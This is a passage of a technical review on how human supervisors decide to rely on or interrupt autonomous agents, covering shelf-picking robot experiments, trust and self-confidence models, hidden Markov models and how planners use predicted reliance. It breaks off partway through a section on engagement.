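# Human decisions to rely on or interrupt an autonomous agent: models of reliance probability and their use in planning

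## The choice to rely on a machine or interrupt it

Many machines now work alone most of the time while a person watches and can stop them. Examples include robot arms, partly automated cars and software agents that fill in web forms. The person repeatedly decides whether to let the machine carry on or to stop it and take over. Researchers in robotics and in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) try to predict this decision. They record what supervisors do, fit a probability model to the records, and give the model to a planner, the program that chooses the machine's next action.

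*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes experiments at Michigan State University in which a robot arm on a mobile base collects groceries in a simulated shop, taking them from shelves and dropping them into a bin. A person watches through live camera views and can steer the arm with a joystick. For each object, the robot either attempts the pick or asks for help. If it asks, the person collects the object with the joystick. If it attempts the pick, the person can let it go ahead, or can interrupt before the arm reaches in, and collect the object by joystick instead.

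Some picks are easy, and some are hard because an obstacle stands in the arm's direct path. The researchers fixed the robot's success rate at 97 per cent on easy picks and 75 per cent on hard ones, with chance deciding each attempt. An attempt fails if the robot hits something or does not get the object safely into the bin. The researchers told participants to earn as many points as they could:

| Robot | Supervisor | Outcome | Points |
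|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Relies | Success | +3 |
| Attempts | Relies | Failure | −4 |
| Attempts | Interrupts | Person collects the object | 0 |
| Asks for help | Collects the object | Person collects the object | +1 |

The 3 points reward collecting an object without human effort. A help request also gets the object into the bin but earns only 1 point because it uses the person's time. The loss of 4 points discourages attempts that are unlikely to succeed. An interruption earns nothing, even though the person then does the same joystick work as after a help request. Mangalindan and colleagues set this reward to zero so that people would interrupt only when they expected the robot to fail.

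If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it earns 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, or 7*p* − 4, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than 4/7, about 57 per cent. Hard picks succeed 75 per cent of the time, so relying on the robot for them earns 1.25 points on average. A supervisor who knew the success rates and cared only about points would therefore interrupt only if something visible showed that a particular pick was going to fail. But people interrupted nearly one hard attempt in five. The briefing had told them that the robot could usually recognise a hard pick and adjust to it, but the paper mentions no success rates in that briefing.

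### Reliance, interruption and help requests

*Reliance* is the supervisor's choice to let the machine carry on with an action it has started or proposed. *Interruption*, also called intervention, override or takeover, is the supervisor's choice to stop the machine and take over without being asked. A *help request* is the machine's choice to stop and hand the task to the person. Interruptions and help requests both leave the person in control, but they differ in who starts the handover. After a help request, the supervisor no longer has to decide whether to rely on the machine, so the trial gives no direct evidence of whether they would have done so.

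Interruptions differ in how much the person takes over. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of automatic parking, where a driver may pause the car until a group of small children has passed, or take the controls for a while to keep it off the ground around a tree. The automation resumes afterwards in both cases, so Herrmann distinguishes intervention from an emergency stop. In the shelf task, the supervisor always takes over the whole pick, and the robot then moves on to the next object.

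Lee and See point out in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that automation can have many modes and that people often rely on it partially. They still describe reliance as on or off to make the subject easier to discuss, and the shelf-task models make the same simplification.

### Relying too much and too little

The standard names for the two errors in reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, and *disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

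Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is, and a sensitive alarm for a rare fault will mostly sound for nothing. Misuse, for its part, is seldom a deliberate shirking of responsibility: *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025)

 reports that definitions from several disciplines agree in treating over-reliance as typically unintentional. The same paper lists some likely sources of under-reliance, among them users who overestimate their own abilities and users who distrust a machine because of its past errors.

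*Appropriate reliance* means relying on the machine when it would do well and interrupting it when it would not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people work with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. In the shelf task, a supervisor who stopped every hard pick would prevent every failure on those picks, but would also give up three successes for each failure prevented.

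Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition, under which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, leads to contradictions. Some teams of a person and an AI adviser do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person followed the advice too rarely. Yet when researchers sort the errors case by case, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as following the machine more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would to earn the highest expected payoff, and under-reliance as following it less often.

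In the shelf task, a supervisor who lets every hard pick go ahead over-relies one time in four by the usual definition, but makes no mistakes by the payoff standard, because relying earns 1.25 points on average and interrupting earns none. This assumes that the supervisor cannot tell which picks will fail. If they can, some interruptions are right by either standard.

### Why reliance is neither trust nor agreement

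Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and they treat reliance as behaviour. In the framework they adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever their level of trust.

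Conversely, a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, cites recent evidence that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely appropriately. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what supervisors did.

Agreement with an AI's recommendation is also a poor measure of reliance on it. Much research on reliance concerns advice, where a person makes a judgement, sees an AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with AI advice. If a participant first answers influenza and the AI also recommends influenza, a final answer of influenza doesn't show what effect the advice had.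 For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance on advice as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgement.

The shelf task avoids this difficulty because the robot acts instead of advising, so reliance means not interrupting. But the record is the same whether the supervisor judged that the arm would succeed or was looking elsewhere. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a second version of the experiment that takes attention into account. Participants supervised the robot while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball, and Mangalindan and Srivastava used their tracking performance to estimate their *engagement*, meaning how far their attention was on the ball and not on the robot.

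### The probability that the supervisor will rely

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that something else is true. The chance that a supervisor interrupts, given that the pick is hard and the robot attempts it, is written P(interrupt | hard, attempt), where the upright bar means "given". The simplest way to estimate it is to count. Mangalindan and colleagues divided the number of interrupted hard attempts by the number of all hard attempts and got 0.1848, so supervisors relied on the robot in about 82 per cent of hard attempts. On easy picks the interruption probability was only 0.006. A single rate for all attempts, at roughly the experiment's mix of easy and hard picks, would be about 7 per cent, which is far too high for easy picks and far too low for hard ones.

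A planner needs this number because the value of acting alone depends on whether the person will allow it. Suppose the robot faces a hard pick. Asking for help earns 1 point for certain. If the supervisor were sure to rely, attempting would earn 1.25 on average, and the robot should attempt. But the supervisor may interrupt, and then the attempt earns nothing. With a reliance probability *r*, the value of attempting is

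$$r \times 1.25 + (1 - r) \times 0 = 1.25\,r.$$

At *r* = 0.8152, attempting a hard pick is worth 1.02 points, 0.02 more than asking. The break-even reliance probability is 0.8. If the supervisor lets only 70% of hard attempts go ahead, an attempt is worth 0.875 points and the robot should ask. On easy picks, attempting is worth about 2.8 points, so the robot has no reason to ask.

Because the average on hard picks lies so close to break-even, the planner gains from knowing when a particular supervisor is above or below it. Counting becomes impractical once reliance depends on quantities such as trust and engagement, which can take many values. Simply adding up their effects does not work either, since the total could fall below 0 or rise above 1. The *logistic function* solves this by turning any number *s* into a probability:

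$$P(\text{rely}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a \times \text{trust} + c \times \text{engagement} + b.$$

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *s* is a score. The weights *a* and *c* set how strongly trust and engagement move the score, and *b* sets its starting level. Scores of −2, 0, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a little more trust can noticeably raise the probability that an undecided supervisor will rely on the machine, but has little effect if the supervisor was already almost certain to rely on it. Mangalindan and Srivastava use this form, with separate weights for easy and hard picks. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded decisions most probable.

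### Hidden states and planning ahead

In these models, a supervisor's trust is a *hidden state*, meaning that it affects behaviour but the planner cannot observe it directly and must infer it from what the supervisor does. The planner's *belief* is its current probability for each value of the hidden state. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor with high trust interrupts 5 per cent of hard attempts, a supervisor with low trust interrupts 50 per cent, and the planner at first considers high and low trust equally likely. If 100 supervisors of each kind each oversaw one hard attempt, we would expect 5 interruptions from the high-trust group and 50 from the low-trust group. After seeing an interruption, the planner should therefore raise the probability of low trust from 50 to about 91 per cent (50/55). If the supervisor relies instead, the probability of high trust rises only from 50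 to about 66 per cent (95/145).

Trust also changes over time. Models of this change usually start from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds the hidden Markov model on this idea and uses it to tag words with their parts of speech. Researchers can learn to do this from text in which every word is already tagged correctly. Records of supervisors' behaviour have no such labels for trust. Researchers can ask people to rate their trust, but a model fitted to behaviour alone needs methods that work without labels.

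A *Markov decision process* adds choices and rewards to a Markov chain. It has four parts, and the shelf task supplies each of them:

- The states describe the situation: in the version by Mangalindan and colleagues, whether trust is high or low, whether the latest experience with the robot was good or bad, and whether the next pick is easy or hard.
- The actions are the robot's options, to attempt or to ask.
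- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action.
- The rewards are the expected points.

A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total over time. Mangalindan and colleagues count a point in the next trial as worth 0.99 of a point now, a point in the trial after that as 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Under the Markov assumption, a failure ten picks ago can affect the supervisor's choice only through its effect on the present state, so a person who remembers one bad collision and watches for that kind of shelf from then on does not fit the model well.

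Planning over many trials can reverse the one-step comparison between 1.02 and 1. If a failure lowers trust, an attempt now may also lose points later, when the supervisor interrupts a pick that would have succeeded. A help request may be worth more than its single point if it keeps the supervisor willing to rely later. Because trust is hidden, the problem is strictly a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), and the planner must choose actions based on its belief about trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava instead use model predictive control. Their planner looks five trials ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

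## Why people rely: trust, self-confidence and attention

To plan several trials ahead, a machine needs at least a rough model of what raises or lowers its supervisor's reliance. Researchers have mainly studied trust in the machine, confidence in one's own skill, the tendency to stay in the current mode, and attention.

### Trust

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews experiments that varied how often the automation was right. Trust and use rose together as reliability increased, and some of the studies suggest that reliability affects use partly through trust.

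The link between trust and use is much weaker in comparisons between people. Patton averaged the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation and got 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest was based on only six people. The journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

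If one supervisor rates their trust at 8 and another at 6, those ratings are little help to a planner in predicting which of them will interrupt. A drop from 8 to 6 in one person's rating after they watch the machine fail is probably more informative.

### Self-confidence

In this research, *self-confidence* is a person's belief that they can do the task well by hand. Lee and Moray brought it into the study of reliance with experiments published in 1992 and 1994, which are closely tied to Lee's doctoral thesis under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults to see how participants responded.

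The 1992 paper models trust as a time series, in which each value depends partly on the one before. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2015), in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, who use a model of this kind in simulations without human participants, write it as

$$T_t = A\,T_{t-1} + B_1 P_t - B_2 P_{t-1} + D_1 F_t - D_2 F_{t-1}.$$

Here *T* is trust, *P* is the machine's performance, *F* is its fault rate, and *t* counts the trials. The coefficient *A* sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, report that *A* = 0.5 fitted the 1992 data well. With that value, if a fault lowers trust by 20 points and nothing else changes, trust is still 10 points down after one trial and 5 points down after two. In practice trust could recover less fully, because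 trust in an automatic pump controller did not fully return when the controller became reliable again.

Trust alone did not explain who used automatic control. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from the 1992 experiment, each based on 18 people. All three are slightly negative (−0.23, −0.18 and −0.17), but with so few people, none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Lee and Moray's answer was that people compare the machine with themselves. Someone who rates their trust at 7 and their self-confidence at 9 will take manual control. Someone else who gives ratings of 5 and 3 will leave the automation on, despite trusting it less. In the 1994 study participants rated both after every trial, and the difference between the ratings correlated strongly with their use of automatic control. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and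 Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the resulting model:

$$\text{Auto}_t = \varphi\,\text{Auto}_{t-1} + A_1\,(T - SC)_t + A_2\,\text{Bias} + a_t.$$

*Auto* is the percentage of automatic control, *SC* is self-confidence, *Bias* is the person's standing preference for manual operation, and *a* is random variation. The coefficient *φ* sets how much of the previous trial's use carries over, regardless of what the person now thinks of the machine.

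Patton tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence again with about 150 students, who sent off trucks as they filled with packages while also matching package codes. The students chose twice whether to use an alert that signalled when a truck was full and was right about 86 per cent of the time. Those who turned it down both times had far more self-confidence than trust. The gap was smaller among those who used it once, and smallest among those who used it both times. But the students rated their trust and self-confidence after each choice, so working with or without the alert may have affected the ratings.

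The same experiment suggests that people act on how well they think they are doing. Harder package codes cut matching accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent and correct truck dispatches from 63 to 57 per cent, but self-confidence and use of the alert barely changed. In a later experiment, Patton changed how difficult a task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and found that perceived workload influenced use.

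### Inertia and the build-up of preference

*Inertia* is the tendency to stay in the current mode after the reasons for choosing it have changed. The coefficient *φ* measures inertia but does not explain it. Gao and Lee offer an explanation based on decision field theory, a psychological account of how people deliberate over a single choice.

In that theory, a person's attention shifts between the things that might happen, and each shift changes their preference. Gao and Lee illustrate this with an operator who expects a fault in either the automation or the manual controls. If the automation is faulty, relying on it loses 500 points and manual control gains 200. If the manual controls are faulty, relying on the automation gains 500 points and manual control loses 200. Suppose the operator gives 40 per cent of their attention to a fault in the automation and the rest to a fault in the manual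 controls. Relying is then worth 100 points on average and manual control −40, so each moment of thought adds an average of 140 points in favour of relying, with random variation as attention shifts. The operator decides when the running total passes a threshold.

Supervisors make this choice again and again, and what they choose affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore link the decisions together. At each step the operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is, and another about how capable they are by hand. Trust then moves part of the way towards the first belief, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards the second. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. If the operator sees both capabilities accurately, it follows

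$$\text{Pref}_n = (1-s)\,\text{Pref}_{n-1} + s\,(C_A - C_M) + \text{noise},$$

where *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the capabilities of the automation and of manual control, and *s* is the weight on new information. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when preference falls below −*θ*. They switch back only when it rises above +*θ*.

This example sets *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27, two values that Gao and Lee used, and leaves out the noise. Preference has settled at 0.6 in favour of the automation when a fault makes the automation worse than manual control by 0.6. Preference drops to 0 and then to −0.3, so the operator takes over at the second step. When the fault ends, preference climbs to 0.15 and then to 0.375. At 0.15 the operator already slightly prefers the automation but keeps working by hand because the preference is still below *θ*.

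Gao and Lee tested the model on records from an experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a later version of the juice plant over three days. Each four-minute trial began in automatic control, so leaving it on was reliance and taking over was an interruption. Faults in the automation or in the manual controls grew over ten trials. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the distribution of operators' reliance. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

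Changing one setting at a time shows where the inertia comes from. In the condition with the 79 per cent fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept swapping modes during a trial and the real ones hardly ever did. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the fit to 4 per cent, because the simulated operators never changed their first choice. But setting *s* to 1, which makes trust and self-confidence follow new information at once, still gave a fit of 77 per cent. The operators' reluctance to switch over a small difference therefore explains most of when they switched, and slow-changing trust adds little.

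The simulated operators' choices also follow the logistic curve introduced earlier. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the fitted curve gives a 61 per cent chance of automatic control. The chance rises to 95 per cent when trust is higher by 0.5, and falls to 11 per cent when self-confidence is higher by 0.5.

Inertia may also arise because people who have taken over can no longer see how well the machine would do. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to the automation sooner after a fault ended if its performance was always visible than if it was visible only during use. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust returned quickly in some experiments and not in others, though they did not test the idea on people. The shelf-picking robot's performance is visible only during use. A supervisor who interrupts a pick never finds out whether it would have succeeded, so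 an unnecessary interruption does not correct the doubt that prompted it.

### Trust and self-confidence in one model

A rule that subtracts self-confidence from trust treats a person who is high on both the same as a person who is low on both, because the difference is zero in each case. Williams and colleagues avoided this by keeping trust and self-confidence as separate hidden states, each either high or low, and letting each affect how the other changes.

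The data came from an online game in which players used a mouse to steer a penguin past six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an assistant, which made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse. Whether this helped depended on how the person played. After round five, the researchers changed the strength of the assistance to raise or lower trust. Players rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 after each round. The researchers kept the data from 340 players and excluded 27 others who seemed to have dragged the penguin across the screen without trying.

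Williams and colleagues fitted the model to the players' choices and self-confidence ratings, and held back the trust ratings as a check. It gives these probabilities of switching the assistant on:

| Trust | Self-confidence | Probability of relying |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 89% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| Low | Low | 51% |
| Low | High | 10% |

Under the subtraction rule, reliance should be highest in the second row, where people trust the assistant and doubt themselves. In the fitted model, the probability of reliance there is only about 50%. Trust has a large effect on reliance when self-confidence is high and almost none when it is low.

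The researchers named the hidden states in that table after fitting the model, partly by assuming that high trust goes with high reliance, so the gap between 89 and 10 per cent is not independent proof that trust matters. When they grouped rounds by the players' own ratings, reliance was high whenever trust was high, which is hard to reconcile with the 50 per cent in the table's second row. The model's "high trust" evidently differs somewhat from what players meant when they rated their trust.

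The model predicted choices better than the subtraction rule. Williams and colleagues compared the two by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly picked round where the player relied above one where they did not. Guessing would score 0.5, the rule scored 0.58 and the model scored 0.72. But the model has 152 adjustable parameters, and the researchers calculated its score on all 340 players, including those they had fitted it to. They did check the overall fit on held-out halves of the data and saw little sign of overfitting.

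*Coupling* means that a round's effect on trust depends on the player's self-confidence, and its effect on self-confidence depends on the player's trust. In the fitted model, when players who are low on both do worse, with more collisions and a slower time, their trust rises with a probability of at least 98 per cent, while their self-confidence almost certainly stays low. Williams and colleagues interpret this as players blaming themselves rather than the assistant. Players with high self-confidence who have fewer collisions and a faster time are very likely to keep the same level of trust.

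Some of the other transitions are hard to believe. When players low in both trust and self-confidence improve with the weakest assistance, the model gives a 99.8 per cent chance that their trust rises, but with the middle level of assistance the chance is 1.6 per cent. Such a large difference between neighbouring settings seems more likely to come from fitting so many parameters to ten rounds per player than from how people behave. The general finding that a failure can lower trust in one person and raise it in another is easier to accept than any single number.

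### Judged and inattentive reliance

All of these models treat reliance as the result of a judgement about the machine, but a supervisor may also rely on it because they were not looking. Suppose three supervisors each oversee 100 attempts by the shelf-picking robot. Researchers have planted an error in 20 randomly chosen attempts, and a careful observer could see each error before the arm reaches in. Two of the supervisors watch every attempt, but one judges well and the other badly. The third is busy with something else and looks at only 36 attempts.

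| | Watches, judges well | Watches, judges badly | Looks at 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts relied on | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Planted errors stopped (of 20) | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Sound attempts stopped (of 80) | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Relied on without looking | 0 | 0 | 64 |

If a log records only choices, all three people have a reliance probability of 82 per cent. The planted errors distinguish the good judge from the other two, but the bad judge and the busy supervisor both miss 13 errors. The researchers would need to know where each person was looking to tell those two apart. An alert before a risky pick could help the busy supervisor, but would do little for someone who is already watching and misreads what they see. Similarly, when a user approves a dangerous command from a coding agent, the approval alone doesn't show whether they misjudged the command or never read it.

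A planner that infers trust from reliance without accounting for attention will also mistake a distracted supervisor for a trusting one. In the earlier invented example, the reliance rate was 95 per cent for high trust and 50 per cent for low trust, so one act of reliance raised the probability of high trust from 50 to 66 per cent. Now suppose there is an even chance that the supervisor was not looking, and that a supervisor who is not looking always relies. The two rates become 97.5 and 75 per cent, and the same act raises the probability of high trust only to 57 per cent.

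That calculation assumes that people who trust the automation more look away no more often than others, which may be wrong. Patton found that people with more trust tend to monitor the automation less with their eyes, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average is based on correlations from groups of only 35 and 6 people.

Eye tracking is the most direct way to find out whether somebody looked. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, list fixation time and pupil size among the possible proxies for trust, and note that team members must wear or carry sensors to supply such data. But looking less does not always mean trusting more. Patton describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people under a heavier workload spent less time looking at the automated task, while their trust and reliance stayed the same. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky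 and colleagues, people under a heavier workload looked less and also trusted less. Gaze is therefore better used to measure attention, separately from trust, and it does not show what the person concluded from looking.

Scores on a second task, such as the tracking scores from the moving-ball experiment, are easier to collect, but a skilled player may track the ball well and still keep an eye on the robot. Comparing each person's score with their score when they do only that task would partly correct for differences in skill.

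Planted errors test whether a person would act on a visible problem, which neither gaze nor tracking can test. Researchers have to use them sparingly, because Lee and Moray found that faults lower trust and that the effect lasts for several trials. Catching several planted errors can therefore change how much a supervisor relies on the agent, which is what the researchers are trying to measure.

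## Models in which reliance follows a changing level of trust

A supervisor's trust changes as they watch a machine succeed and fail, so a planner that looks several trials ahead has to predict those changes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, point out that most earlier studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, even though trust can grow or decay along the way.

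The models described here have two parts. A *transition model* predicts the supervisor's trust after a trial from their trust before it and what happened during it. A *choice model* gives the probability that the supervisor relies on the machine, based on their current trust and the situation, such as whether the pick is hard. Under the Markov assumption, two supervisors who have the same trust and face the same pick have the same reliance probability, even if one of them has just watched a collision.

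### An early model that runs during the task

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University introduced OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), one of the first models of this kind to run while people worked. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full. Participants watched a simulated drone follow coastlines, roads and forest paths, and took over the steering when it strayed.

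OPTIMo treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 and can update its estimate every three seconds. Trust rises or falls with the drone's performance, at rates fitted to each person. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 every three seconds while the drone did well, fell by 0.0118 when it first failed, and fell by 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure. The probability that the person takes over is a logistic function of the level of trust, its latest change, and whether the person had some other reason to take over. The model includes the last term because participants also took over to steer the drone towards a new target, which does not indicate distrust.

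Xu fitted a separate OPTIMo model to each of 21 participants' first five sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings in the next five. The typical error was 0.16 with updates every three seconds and 0.12 with one update per session. An older regression model with the same weights for everyone had an error of 0.14, but it used information about the drone's performance that a robot would not normally have. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, though with five ratings per person a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant.

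### A model with two levels of trust

For the shelf-picking robot, Mangalindan and colleagues used a simpler model in which trust is either high or low. They recruited 39 students, each of whom supervised 41 easy picks and 30 hard ones. The robot asked for help at random, on 10 per cent of easy picks and 33 per cent of hard ones. The researchers excluded six participants who had ignored the robot, kept checking their phones or failed to follow basic instructions. The remaining 33 records suit a model of trust better, but the exclusions also remove some of the inattentive reliance that would occur outside the laboratory.

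The model is an *input-output hidden Markov model*. Its state changes by chance and can only be inferred, as in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but the probability of each change depends on inputs. The inputs are the difficulty of the pick, whether the robot attempted it or asked, and whether the supervisor's experience was good or bad. Successes and requests on hard picks count as good experiences, while failures, interruptions and requests on easy picks count as bad ones.

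If somebody had noted on every trial whether trust was high or low, the researchers could have estimated all the probabilities by counting. The *Baum-Welch algorithm* makes up for the missing notes as follows:

1. Guess the starting probability of high trust, the reliance probabilities and the transition probabilities.
2. For every trial, use these guesses to calculate the probability that trust was high, given everything that the supervisor did before and after it.
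3. Treat those probabilities as fractions of a count, and estimate all the parameters again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The final estimates can illustrate step 2. Trust starts high with a probability of 0.82. On hard picks, supervisors interrupt 6 per cent of attempts if their trust is high and 57 per cent if it is low. Suppose that the first pick is hard and the supervisor interrupts. The probability that their trust was high is then

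$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.06}{0.82 \times 0.06 + 0.18 \times 0.57} \approx 0.32.$$

Step 3 therefore counts the first interruption as 0.32 of an interruption at high trust and 0.68 of one at low trust. Later trials can change these fractions. For example, if the supervisor lets the next few hard picks go ahead, it becomes less likely that trust was low at the first interruption. To estimate reliance at low trust, the algorithm adds up the low-trust fractions for the hard attempts that went ahead and divides by the sum of the low-trust fractions for all hard attempts.

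Each round of the algorithm produces estimates that make the recorded decisions at least as probable as the previous estimates did, but the algorithm can settle on a local maximum instead of the best estimates overall.

In the fitted model, supervisors almost always rely on the robot for easy picks, with a probability of 1.00 at high trust and 0.97 at low trust. On hard picks the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.43. Trust changes as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

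| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pick, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Easy pick, failure or interruption | 0.29 (0.19) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Easy pick, request for help | 1.00 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.34) |
| Hard pick, success | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Hard pick, failure or interruption | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| Hard pick, request for help | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.17) |

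Suppose a supervisor has an 80 per cent chance of being in the high-trust state, which makes the reliance probability on a hard pick about 84 per cent. If the robot then fails at a hard pick, the chance of high trust drops to 56 per cent and the reliance probability on the next hard pick to 72 per cent. A failure at an easy pick would instead reduce the reliance probability to 55 per cent, and an easy success afterwards would not raise it. After the hard failure, one request for help on a hard pick would raise the reliance probability only from 72 to 74 per cent.

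Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a request can restore trust because the robot appears cautious. They base this on the 0.13 in the table, but its standard error of 0.17 is larger than the estimate, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimate is also almost the same as the 0.12 for a failure or interruption, which would not be considered trust repair. The 0.64 for a hard success is better supported, but the range within two standard errors still runs from 0.10 to the maximum of 1.

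Even if the estimates are right, asking restores trust more slowly than attempting a hard pick. When the robot attempts a hard pick at low trust, the supervisor relies on it with probability 0.43, it succeeds with probability 0.75, and the success restores trust with probability 0.64. The attempt therefore restores trust with probability 0.21, compared with 0.13 for asking. The main reason to ask at low trust must be to avoid the points lost when the supervisor interrupts.

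The uncertainty is large because low trust was uncommon. Supervisors relied on the robot for about 82 per cent of hard attempts. In the model, the probability of reliance is 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when it is low, which gives that average only if trust was high about three-quarters of the time. Of some 660 hard attempts in the experiment, roughly 160 would have occurred when trust was low. Supervisors would have let about 70 of those go ahead, and about 50 would have succeeded. The estimate of 0.64 is based on those 50 or so unlabelled trials.

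Mangalindan and colleagues also fitted one set of probabilities to the pooled data from all participants. In this model, a cautious person who interrupts half of all hard picks, regardless of how the robot performs, would appear to have lost trust and never regained it. Lasting differences between people may therefore account for some of the lasting loss of trust in the model.

### A model with continuous trust and engagement

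Mangalindan and Srivastava replaced the two levels with a continuous scale. Eleven students each supervised 30 easy and 30 hard picks alongside the moving-ball task, and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every trial. The fitted transition model is

$$T_{t+1} = 0.92\,T_t + b + \text{noise},$$

where *b* depends on what happened in the trial. Trust loses 8 per cent of its value each time, and the event adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A positive *b* therefore does not mean that the event raises trust. If the same event kept happening, trust would move towards the level at which the loss and the gain cancel out, which is *b*/0.08:

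| What happened | *b* | Level that trust moves towards | Change if trust is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pick, success | 0.78 | 9.75 | +0.22 |
| Easy pick, success | 0.76 | 9.5 | +0.20 |
| Hard pick, request for help | 0.52 | 6.5 | −0.04 |
| Easy pick, request for help | 0.26 | 3.25 | −0.30 |
| Interruption | −0.12 | Bottom of the scale | −0.68 |
| Easy pick, failure | −0.38 | Bottom of the scale | −0.94 |
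| Hard pick, failure | −0.43 | Bottom of the scale | −0.99 |

Repeated requests on hard picks move trust towards 0.52/0.08 = 6.5. A supervisor's trust rises from 3 to 3.28 after one request and to about 4.2 after five, while trust that starts at 8 falls to 7.88 after one request. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust, but in their model this holds only when trust is below 6.5. The average rating after a request on a hard pick was 6.98, close to this level, so a request barely changed a typical participant's trust.

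A failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it. If trust starts at 7, it takes four successes to make up for one failure. Trust ratings averaged 7.37 after a success and 6.6 after a failure, which is consistent with this. They averaged 6.17 after an interruption, but people who interrupt probably trust the robot less to begin with, so this does not show that interrupting lowers trust.

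Some of these coefficients were estimated from very few trials. The robot asked for help on about 10 per cent of easy picks, or roughly 33 times in the whole experiment, and failed on easy picks only about a dozen times. Participants gave slightly higher ratings after requests on easy picks than after requests on hard picks, yet the fitted coefficient for easy requests is only half as large.

Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted the transition model with *expectation-maximisation*, the general method of which Baum-Welch is one case. The expectation step estimates trust on every trial from the current parameters, and the maximisation step chooses new parameters to fit those estimates. Because trust is now a number, the estimate for each trial is a bell curve instead of a pair of probabilities. The estimates draw on the participants' ratings, but the model treats each rating as trust plus random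 error. With the fitted amounts of noise, a new rating moves the estimate about 60 per cent of the way from the predicted value to the rating. If the model predicts 7.2 and the participant answers 6, the estimate becomes about 6.5, before later ratings adjust it again.

Engagement has a similar equation:

$$G_{t+1} = 0.19\,G_t + d + \text{noise}.$$

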